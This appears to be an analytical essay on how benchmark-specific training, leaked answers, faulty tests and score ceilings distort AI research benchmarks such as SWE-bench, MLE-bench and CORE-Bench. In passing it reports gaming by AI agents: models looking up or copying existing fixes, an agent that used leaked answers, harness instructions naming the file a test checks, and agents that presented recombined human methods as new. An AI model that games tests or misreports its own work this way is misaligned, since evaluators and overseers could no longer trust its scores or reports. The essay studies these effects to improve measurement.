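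These cases overlap with David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

Regressional Goodhart occurs because choosing the model with the highest score selects partly for skill and partly for gain and luck. With a gain variance of 1, as above, the best of ten models would score about 2.3 points above average, but its skill would be only about 1.0 point above average. The effect is strongest when gain varies widely between developers.

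Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure through something other than the quality it is supposed to measure. Research skill raises a model's benchmark score, but so does memorizing the winning solutions to old Kaggle competitions, which doesn't improve skill. A gain that grows as developers train more for the benchmark is mainly of this kind. If the training also improves skill, the problem is limited to the part of the gain that the improvement in skill didn't cause.

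Under extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A forecaster might use 2024 models to estimate how RE-Bench scores relate to usefulness in real research, then apply that estimate to much higher scores that models reached after heavy training on similar tasks. This mistake becomes more likely as the benchmark-specific gain grows.

Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own aims. A developer has a reason to train for the benchmark if it wants an impressive launch, and a reason not to if it wants to stay below a safety threshold. Because developers differ in their incentives and scruples, the resulting gains differ too. A gain common to all models fits none of the four kinds of Goodhart effect well, because it doesn't weaken the relationship between score and skill.

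### The objection that scores only rank models

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that skill has no units, whereas the score model treats it as measurable in units, like temperature. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Similarly, Lewis accepts that benchmark scores rank models roughly correctly but denies that they measure the size of the gaps, so a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in skill, or the reverse.

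Lewis applies the objection to composite measures too. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve. Where benchmarks have equally steep curves, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability on each of them, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points to a comparison in which a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fitted the data about as well as the curve. The size of the gaps in capability therefore can't be determined from the data.

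Measuring skill by time horizon gives odder results. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If skill were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more skill than all earlier AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little over one doubling.

The objection is a good reason not to take the 0.44 literally, since the figure would change with the units of skill. But Lewis may concede too much in saying that the order survives, "all else equal". In the table above, a gain that only A had reversed the order of A and B. Benchmark-specific gain can also be measured without units of skill, by estimating how many tasks a model passes only because it trained for them, even if nobody can say how much skill those tasks represent.

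### Ways to estimate the gain

Any estimate of benchmark-specific gain needs a second score that the gain should affect less or not at all. The most common choice is a score on fresh tasks. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) divided coding problems by whether they were published before or after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. The models had probably seen the earlier problems but not the later ones.

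The trouble is that newer problems may simply be harder. A comparison model that trained on neither group can help to correct for this:

gain ≈ (known − fresh, trained model) − (known − fresh, comparison model)

Suppose the trained model scores 70% on known tasks and 50% on fresh ones, while the comparison model scores 40% and 35%. The trained model drops 20 points and the comparison model drops 5, so the estimated benchmark-specific gain is 15 points. This assumes that the extra difficulty of the fresh tasks lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, a version of the assumption Lewis disputes. The method works best when the models have similar scores.

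Newly written tasks also become known over time. The company Datacurve built DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, from scratch and kept its solutions out of the public projects they concern. Epoch AI notes that this limits the risk that models train on them. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, then changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun of the comparison between the original and altered tasks with two recent models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

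The drops of 13 and 16 points may overstate the benchmark-specific gain, because changing the tasks may also have made them harder. If the added difficulty lowered both models' scores equally, the comparison is evidence only of a 2.5-point difference between their gains. Estimating the whole gain would require a model that had never trained for the original tasks, or data on how long people take with each version.

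Sometimes a model's output shows directly what the model has seen. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, and hidden tests check the result. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the task's instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found such unexplained knowledge in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. This is good evidence that something from the tests reached the model, but it doesn't show how many tasks the model passed because of it.

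The same researchers put a number on leaks in base models, the raw models that exist before post-training. They gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to reproduce other questions from the test, word for word and with the correct answers. The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the average over 20 general benchmarks:

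| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last after the correction, so this is a real case of a gain that differs between developers and distorts the ranking. But the correction lowers scores too much to serve as an estimate of skill. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, falls from 100% to 3.7%, and a model this capable would surely solve many of those problems without having seen them. The 16.6 points are better treated as an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed, and leaks that the method missed could have added more.

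Another approach is to split the tasks at random into a public half and a private half. The halves should be about equally hard, so a higher score on the public half suggests that the model has seen those tasks. But this comparison detects only exposure to particular tasks. A developer that trains a model on thousands of similar tasks will raise its score on both halves, and the comparison will not reveal the gain. The private tasks may also leak, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the tasks to that company.

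Changing the harness tests whether a gain depends on the software around the model. MLExpert lost 3.0 points on MLE-bench Lite when Du and colleagues moved it from its home harness to Claude Code. After the same move, Nex-N2.5-mini, a model of similar size, lost 10.6 points, Kimi K3 stayed level, GLM-5.3 gained 4.6 and Ornith-1.5 gained 7.6. MLExpert's loss is well within this range, so there is little sign that its score depends unusually on the home harness.

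Changing what the harness allows can matter more than changing its design. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by the coding company Cursor on SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks based on problems that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had looked up the existing fix. Scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the projects' history and restricted the internet. Cursor sells a coding tool and published its account as a blog post, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the test.

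Finally, a forecaster can compare a model's score with what its other results predict. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the formula σ(α · (C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The forecaster estimates C from every benchmark except the suspect one, then uses it to predict the excluded score. If α is 1 and C is one unit above D, the prediction is 73%. An actual score of 88% would leave 15 points unexplained.

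Those 15 points might be benchmark-specific gain, or the model might really be better at machine learning than at other things. If the developer also trained for the other benchmarks, the prediction is too high, which hides part of the gain. Lewis adds that the index uses only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and that most of the models were tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

MLExpert's results show how imprecise such predictions can be. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tie with MLExpert on MLE-bench Lite, but each matched nine of the ten published results in the short version of NatureBench, while MLExpert matched seven in the same harness. Yet Nex-N2.5-mini matched eight, despite a medal rate of only 47.0% on MLE-bench Lite. Since a much weaker performer on MLE-bench Lite can beat MLExpert on NatureBench, MLExpert's shortfall of two tasks means very little.

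### An experiment with new tasks

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that comes close to the design the score model requires, with tuned tasks, new tasks and an untuned comparison. The experiment used three methods to improve the harness around OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and kept the model itself fixed. It therefore measures the effect of tuning a harness and does not show whether training a model's weights would have the same effect.

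Wang and colleagues used 22 tasks labeled hard in the benchmark, 12 with a 15-minute time limit and ten with a 30-minute limit. In the first phase, each method could run the agent 200 times on the 15-minute tasks and revise the harness in response. The researchers then tested the revised agents on all 22 tasks, including the ten that the methods had not worked on. In the second phase, each method had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22. Every test consisted of two attempts per task.

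GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions using records of its attempts, while Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the harness's code. RELAI-VCL can change both the instructions and the code, and rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it could already do. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

| Harness | 12 tuned tasks | All 22, before second tuning | 10 new tasks alone | All 22, after second tuning |
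|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues measure transfer by the score on all 22 tasks, including the 12 that the methods were tuned on. The column for the ten new tasks, calculated by subtracting the passes on those 12 from the total, shows a sharper contrast. GEPA raised the score by 8 points on the tuned tasks and lowered it by 15 on the new ones. Meta Harness gained only 4 points on the tuned tasks but 20 on the new ones. Its gain on the new tasks was slightly larger than that of RELAI-VCL, which led on every measure that included the tuned tasks.

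The formula for known and fresh tasks gives a gain specific to the tuned tasks of about 23 points for GEPA, 2 for RELAI-VCL and −16 for Meta Harness. The negative figure is a sign of noise. Ten tasks with two attempts each give only 20 results, and even if the attempts were independent, each estimate would have a standard error of about 20 points. The numbers alone are consistent with GEPA having done no harm to the agent's performance on new tasks.

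The instructions that GEPA wrote are more convincing evidence of benchmark-specific gain. They grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and 195 in the second, and they included lessons for specific, named tasks. The lesson for a web server setup task gave the name and folder of the file that the test looks for. Such advice is useless for almost any other task. By contrast, Meta Harness improved how the agent detects that a command has finished, and RELAI-VCL added checks before the agent declares a task complete. Those changes could help with any task that involves typing commands.

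GEPA's score on all 22 tasks then rose from 54.5% to 72.7% once it could tune for them all. Someone who saw only this last score, or only the first, would conclude that GEPA works well. The researchers could see the loss on new tasks only because they had held back ten tasks and tested the agents on them before letting the methods tune for them. Research-automation scores are usually reported without such a test, so the reader sees the equivalent of the 72.7%.

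### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark that lost its value partly because models had trained on its contents. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's solution. The benchmark measures programming rather than AI research, but like MLE-bench it consists of old public problems whose solutions are on the internet.

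In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. The audit found two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

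Faulty tests make scores too low. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test, for instance, loads a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

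The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and would be far too high for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had separately estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. A model that could pass none of the 82 could score at most 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% would mean that it solved nearly all the others.

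Memorized solutions make scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so given only a task's identification number, and Claude reproduced a code comment word for word.

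Memory also helps models pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One test required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software. A programmer working only from the task would probably have failed.

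In the score model, a faulty test lowers the scores of all models that don't rely on memory by about the same amount, so it does little harm to comparisons. Once some models remember what the tests require, they gain points from memory, mainly at the top of the scale, where the ordinary tasks no longer separate the models. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. The effect of memory could therefore be large enough to matter, but the comparison doesn't show that memory produced the gain, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks and a model can also guess a required name correctly.

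OpenAI's audit showed that the models had seen at least some of the benchmark's tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added. Rising scores could still have included some real progress, so the evidence does not fully support OpenAI's conclusion that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a mix of public and private projects. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorization when it checked this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision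 counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in another review.

Most of the faults again make the benchmark too strict, but some make it too lenient because the tests don't check everything the description requires. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

The high scores are hard to explain when so many tasks are broken. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks. Even on the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 30 of those. The other 26 or more (about 36 on the engineers' count) had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out or misstated what the tests required. A model might pass such a task by guessing well, following the project's conventions or already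 knowing the fix. Cursor's finding that a model often looked up the fix makes the last explanation plausible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Faulty tests lowered models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, while copied or memorized fixes raised them. Nobody has published the size of each error separately, and correcting only one would leave the scores skewed by the other.

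### What tests exist for MLE-bench and RE-Bench

MLE-bench has had one test of this kind, run by its own developers, Chan and colleagues, in 2024. They suspected that models might recognize a famous competition and recall how people won it. They rewrote all 75 competition descriptions by hand to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and other clues, then ran GPT-4o ten times on the new versions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals.

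This result is reassuring about GPT-4o but is little evidence about later models. The margins of error, 1.0 and 0.6 points, allow for an effect of about two points, which would be a quarter of the total score. The rewriting also left the data unchanged, so a model could still recognize a competition from its files. Chan and colleagues accept that the test does not rule out subtler effects. Most importantly, disguising a competition can only reveal whether a model remembers that competition. A model that had practiced on hundreds of other Kaggle problems would do just as well on the disguised versions, so the test would not detect any gain from that practice.

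Fresh competitions would be more informative. *AutoMind* (2025), which describes an agent for data science, notes that most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023 and that models have probably seen them. The paper adds two recent competitions to its evaluation, but it reports raw scores in each competition's own units, so the results can't be compared directly with a medal rate. Two competitions would also be too few. *AgentGA* (2026) raises the same concern about another set of public Kaggle competitions and suggests also testing on newer or harder-to-find ones.

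Small task sets are a serious obstacle. If a model tries each task once and passes about half, it takes roughly 200 known tasks and 200 fresh ones to estimate the difference between its two pass rates with a standard error of 5 percentage points. MLE-bench has 75 competitions, so the standard error would be about 8 points even with an equally large fresh set. With the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite and as many fresh ones, it would be about 15. Repeated attempts reduce the luck in each result, but they don't make a small set of tasks more representative.

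Developers could separate research skill from benchmark-specific gain much better than outsiders could, because they have versions of the same model from before and after training on research tasks and know what those tasks were. Comparing the two versions on known and fresh competitions would remove most other differences between the models. It would also require fewer tasks, because both versions would attempt the same ones.

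It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable test on RE-Bench. A random split into public and private halves would be nearly useless with only seven environments, since a single environment could decide the result. Altering the tasks, as MaxxBench did, seems more practical. An evaluator could scramble the model's embeddings in a different way, forbid a different set of mathematical operations, or replace the training script with one that is slow for other reasons. Human experts would also have to attempt the new versions, since a lower score might otherwise only mean that those versions are harder. METR's original comparison took 71 eight-hour attempts, so repeating it would be expensive. A developer that learned of the new versions could also start training on similar tasks.

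## Scores that reach their ceiling

A benchmark becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score. In the Epoch Capabilities Index's formula, a model's chance of passing a task depends on the gap between its capability and the task's difficulty. To get from a pass rate p back to that gap, a forecaster takes the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and 2.9 at 95%. If the model tries n equally hard tasks once each, the log-odds have a standard error of about

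1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

With 75 tasks, as in MLE-bench, the standard error of a model's log-odds of passing is 0.23 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.53 at 95%. A benchmark would need about 395 tasks to measure the log-odds at 95% as precisely as 75 tasks measure them at 50%.

Scores near the ceiling measure capability less precisely because few failures are left to count. Suppose a new model is better than an old one by one unit of log-odds on a benchmark of 75 tasks. If the old model passed 50% of the tasks, the new one should pass 73%, or about 17 more tasks. If the old model passed 95%, the new one should pass 98%, or about two more, a difference that luck can easily produce. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the result sets only a lower limit on the model's capability.

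A benchmark's real ceiling may also be below 100%. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model can't score much above 93% on it without cheating, and frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%.

### How the scores rose

The table combines figures from Import AI, Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the MLE-bench leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain, and *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

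| Benchmark | Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | September 2024 | GPT-4o in CORE-Agent | 21.5% |
| | by November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent | 51.1% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.8%, or 95.5% after regrading |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | o1-preview in AIDE | 16.9% |
| | May 2025 | o3 in AIRA-dojo | 31.6% |
| | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Famou-Agent | 43.6% |
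| | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Famou-Agent 2.0 | 59.6% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 in a harness with search | 64.4% |
| | November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 70.7% |
| PostTrainBench | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 25–28% |

The top score on CORE-Bench rose from about a fifth of the tasks to nearly all of them in 15 months, but much of the final jump came from changes to the harness and the grading. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's developers, reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 passed 42% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard harness, and 78% with Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after Kapoor's team corrected the grades on eight tasks it had wrongly marked as failed and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

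Whether the newer model scored higher depended on the harness. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowered the score from 51% to 42% in CORE-Agent and raised it from 42% to 78% in Claude Code.

Some of the other tasks were too easy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' logs and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file without running the code, and 15 tasks with errors. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to encounter either problem. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten, for a total of 39. Scores stayed near the ceiling. Opus 4.6 passed all 39 in CORE-Agent, and several OpenAI agents passed 38. Even for the perfect score, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 100%.

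Agents with the same accuracy can still differ in cost and in which tasks they solve. GPT-5.3-Codex matched one version of GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and cost about 60% less to run. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model solved every task in at least one of the harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues tried, so its failures in the two 82.1% runs came partly from the software around it.

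MLE-bench scores depend on the harness too. Famou-Agent's score rose by 16 points in 11 weeks with the same Gemini model and the same 24-hour limit. That rise doesn't reflect progress in the underlying model, although a better harness does make a better agent. Scores also depend on the time limit. PiEvolve, which mainly uses Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 52.0% of competitions in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24. Chen and colleagues' agent went from 70.7% in 24 hours to 76.0% in 48, a difference of four competitions, with one run at each limit.

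Disarray, an agent combining four models, is listed with a medal rate of 77.8% on the full benchmark in February 2026. Chen and colleagues call 76.0% the highest rate reported, which is true only if Disarray is left out. The leaderboard flags Disarray because its developers acknowledged that it used leaked answers. Chan and colleagues list four competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal the answers. In one, which asks whether a request for free pizza succeeded, a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome. Losing a medal in all four would lower Disarray's score by only 5.3 percentage points, to about 72%. Most of its score is therefore legitimate, unless there are leaks that nobody has listed.

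Chan and colleagues have postponed repairs because changing the tasks would invalidate earlier entries on the leaderboard. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) includes repairs for three of the leaks and for a fourth competition that lacked some of the data an agent needs. Scores on the repaired versions are more meaningful, but they can't extend the existing trend.

The problems are worst in MLE-bench Lite, where seven of the 22 competitions have known problems. One leaks its answers, another's sample file is missing columns, and three have leaderboards so crowded that the top score barely differs from the median. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), Kaggle has permanently closed the other two and removed their data.

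Medals also discard much of the information in a result. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several agents on 17 MLE-bench competitions. Twelve of the competitions produced no gold medals, and one produced 17 of the 31 golds. AIDE had twice the gold rate of another agent, Fusion, yet Fusion ranked about ten percentile points higher on average against the human competitors. A competition in which every agent wins a medal, or none does, can't help to rank them. A benchmark made up of such competitions couldn't separate agents even if the average score were 50%. The standard-error formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard.

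Some high scores are also less comparable than they look. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a score of 72.0% because at least one of three runs won a medal in 54 of 75 competitions. That score should be compared with the 34.1% that o1-preview achieved with eight tries when the benchmark launched, rather than the 16.9% it achieved with one.

Excluding Disarray, the best MLE-bench score rose by 47.5 points in the 16 months to February 2026 and by only 6.3 points in the next nine. In log-odds the gains were 2.2 and 0.3, so scores flattened more than the formula predicts for steady progress toward 100%. The scores fit three explanations. AI research skill may have grown more slowly, the true ceiling could be well below 100% if some medals are out of reach with one GPU and 24 hours, or developers may have lost interest in the benchmark.

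PostTrainBench scores have much more room to rise. The best agents' scores rose from 23.2% in the original paper to between 25% and 28% in April 2026, while the assistant versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Import AI describes this as about half the improvement that human researchers achieved, which is correct when measured from the raw models' score of 7.5%. But the raw models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and measured from there, an agent at 28% achieved only about 30% of the human improvement. Chen and colleagues report that their agent, built on two Gemini models, performed about as well as Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.7.

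Scores can go above 51.1%. An agent has already beaten an official version on function calling, and agents could in principle do so on every test.

### The limit of METR's task suite

METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can measure it well only if the suite contains tasks too hard for the model. According to Lee, the hardest tasks in the suite METR was using in April 2026 take people about 30 hours. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

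That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about two years of progress at the pace Lee uses, one doubling every six or seven months. GPT-5.2 was released two months before Opus 4.6. Its estimate was half as long as the one for Opus 4.6 but still falls inside the interval. Opus 4.6 was probably the better model, but most of the apparent improvement could be noise.

The curve METR fits shows why the upper end is so uncertain. If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would pass about 31% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 50% horizon of 66 hours about 66%. If the suite had five tasks of that length, the first model would pass one or two and the second three or four, so one lucky run could make them look alike. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or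 20.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with only a lower bound of 16 hours on its horizon, and called measurements above that level unreliable with its existing tasks. A lower bound is enough to tell whether a model has passed 16 hours, but it is nearly useless for estimating a growth rate, because the actual horizon could be 17 hours or 100.

Longer tasks would help, and METR turned to them in November 2026, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

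### Scores with no maximum

A benchmark can avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring how far an agent improves something. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the average speed-up over the starting code. Import AI gives these results, along with an estimate that a human researcher needs four to eight hours of work for a fourfold speed-up:

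| Who did the work | Date | Speed-up | Time left of a 100-minute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher, 4–8 hours | | 4× | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× | 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 6.1 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× | 3.3 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 1.9 minutes |

The speed-up rose by 13.5 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and by 22 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which looks like acceleration. But going by the last column, which is calculated from the speed-ups, the same two steps saved 2.8 minutes and then 1.4 minutes, which looks like a test close to its ceiling. The better scale depends on the purpose. Someone who trains many small models might care most about the speed-up, because it determines how many runs fit into a day, while someone waiting for one result would care about the minutes.

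The human figure of 4× applies to four to eight hours of work, so Mythos Preview's average of 52× doesn't show that it is 13 times as good as a researcher. A person who kept going for a month might find most of the same improvements or might get stuck at 10×, and we would need human results at longer time limits to know which. Mythos Preview's runs could also differ widely, since one run at 4× and another at 100× average 52×.

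The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Companies have already put a lot of work into the code that trains their largest models, so an agent is unlikely to find a fifty-fold saving there. Skill at finding such savings is still useful for AI research, but the test can't show how much faster the research would go.

The most important result in a safety test is the first one above the human figure. Anthropic's test could offer some reassurance about Opus 4 in May 2025, when the model scored below that figure. By November, Opus 4.5 had far exceeded it, so the test could no longer offer that reassurance. The later rise to 52× shows that models kept improving at this task, but a company can't use it to judge how close they are to doing a researcher's whole job.

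RE-Bench has the same problem above a score of 1, the level of its reference solutions. Agents could in principle score above 1.5, which Lifland and Jurkovic treat as saturation, but METR's time horizon does not reflect how far a run exceeds the pass mark.

### Skill or targeted training

A model can reach a benchmark's ceiling because it has become a better researcher or because its developer trained it for the test, and the two are harder to tell apart when scores are high. Suppose a model would score 95% on fresh tasks, and training for the benchmark adds one unit of log-odds on the known ones. It would then score about 98% on the known tasks, a difference of two or three passes on a 75-task benchmark. If it started at 50%, the same training effect would raise its score to about 73%, or 17 more passes, which would be obvious. Comparing scores on known tasks with scores on fresh or altered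 ones therefore works best in the middle of the range.

CORE-Bench offers the best evidence because Nadgir and colleagues also tested 12 OpenAI agents on 19 other tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, which the original benchmark didn't cover. The agents, all run in OpenAI's Codex harness, averaged 94% on the 39 corrected tasks and 91% on the 19 others. That difference is less than one task out of 19, so the agents had learned more than the answers to particular papers.

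The individual results leave some room for doubt. GPT-5, the oldest model, scored 5 points higher on the new fields than on the corrected benchmark, while the later GPT-5.3-Codex scored 8 points lower. The formula for known and fresh tasks therefore gives the later model about 13 points more benchmark-specific gain. But the estimate has a standard error of around 12 points, and the smaller set has only 19 tasks, so each is worth 5.3 points. GPT-5.2 and one version of GPT-5.4 passed all 19.

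The way the 19 tasks were chosen may have raised the scores. In the last round of checks, Nadgir and colleagues looked for errors in tasks that the agents had failed, then removed five of them. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but checking only the failed ones can raise scores but not lower them.

The more serious limitation is that all the tasks have the same form. A developer that trained a model on code from thousands of other papers would raise its score in every field, and would also teach it a useful skill, getting unfamiliar research code to run. Nadgir and colleagues had 20 papers' results reproduced by five people, who took 2.1 times as long without an agent as with one. So ceiling scores on CORE-Bench probably reflect skill at this job, whether or not developers trained for it, but they are much weaker evidence of research skill in general.

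Kapoor suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, which would explain the jump from 42% to 78%. Later results make this less likely to be the main reason. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a gap of under 8 points, down from 36. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed, but if the model depended strongly on Claude Code, the gap should have stayed large.

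MLE-bench has no comparable test on new competitions. Harness developers have also had more than a year to try ideas on the same 75 problems, and the score history does not distinguish a better general method from one that happens to suit those problems.

A small experiment shows that targeted training can raise a score while making the underlying work worse. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, let a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model keep training while it worked on two research tasks. Its method had to work in three settings, but the model received scores for only two. Scores in those two settings held steady or improved, while those in the hidden setting fell. A search program that repeatedly modified and selected solutions, without training the model, had the same effect. The experiment covers too few tasks to show how often this happens, but someone who sees only the visible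 scores can't rule it out.

### Harder benchmarks

AIRS-Bench and MLS-Bench both compare agents with published research methods. AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, such as solving math word problems or predicting molecular properties. Lupidi and colleagues gave each agent 24 hours, one GPU and no starter code. Agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The highest average score was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the worst result from any agent and 1 is the best published result.

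That 0.40 is closer to 1 than it sounds, because each tenfold cut in the remaining error adds the same amount to the score. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy raises it as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. On the word-problem task, the best published accuracy is 94.2%. If the worst agent had 50%, an agent with 80% would score 0.43, although it would have closed about two thirds of the gap to the published best in percentage points.

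The agents in AIRS-Bench were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Lupidi and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agents could build only on pretrained models from 2021 or earlier, while some of the results they had to beat were years newer. Those agents were far from saturating the benchmark, but their scores are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

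MLS-Bench is a better guide to recent models. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer or the loss function. The rest of the code is locked, and a limit on the model's size stops the agent from gaining points by making it bigger. On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50 out of 100. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores from at least three settings, so a method that fails in one can't make up for it in another.

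| | First attempt | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | | 42.6 |

The human figure is below 50 because different methods are best in different settings. Opus 4.6 scored 6.6 points below it overall but above it in robotics and optimization. Agents could therefore reach the human average fairly soon, with more than half the scale still above them.

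The work was less impressive than that gap suggests. The agents had the full code of the human methods, and expert reviewers found that the agents mostly recombined parts of those methods and presented the result as new. Across all five models, submissions that resembled the stronger human methods tended to score higher.

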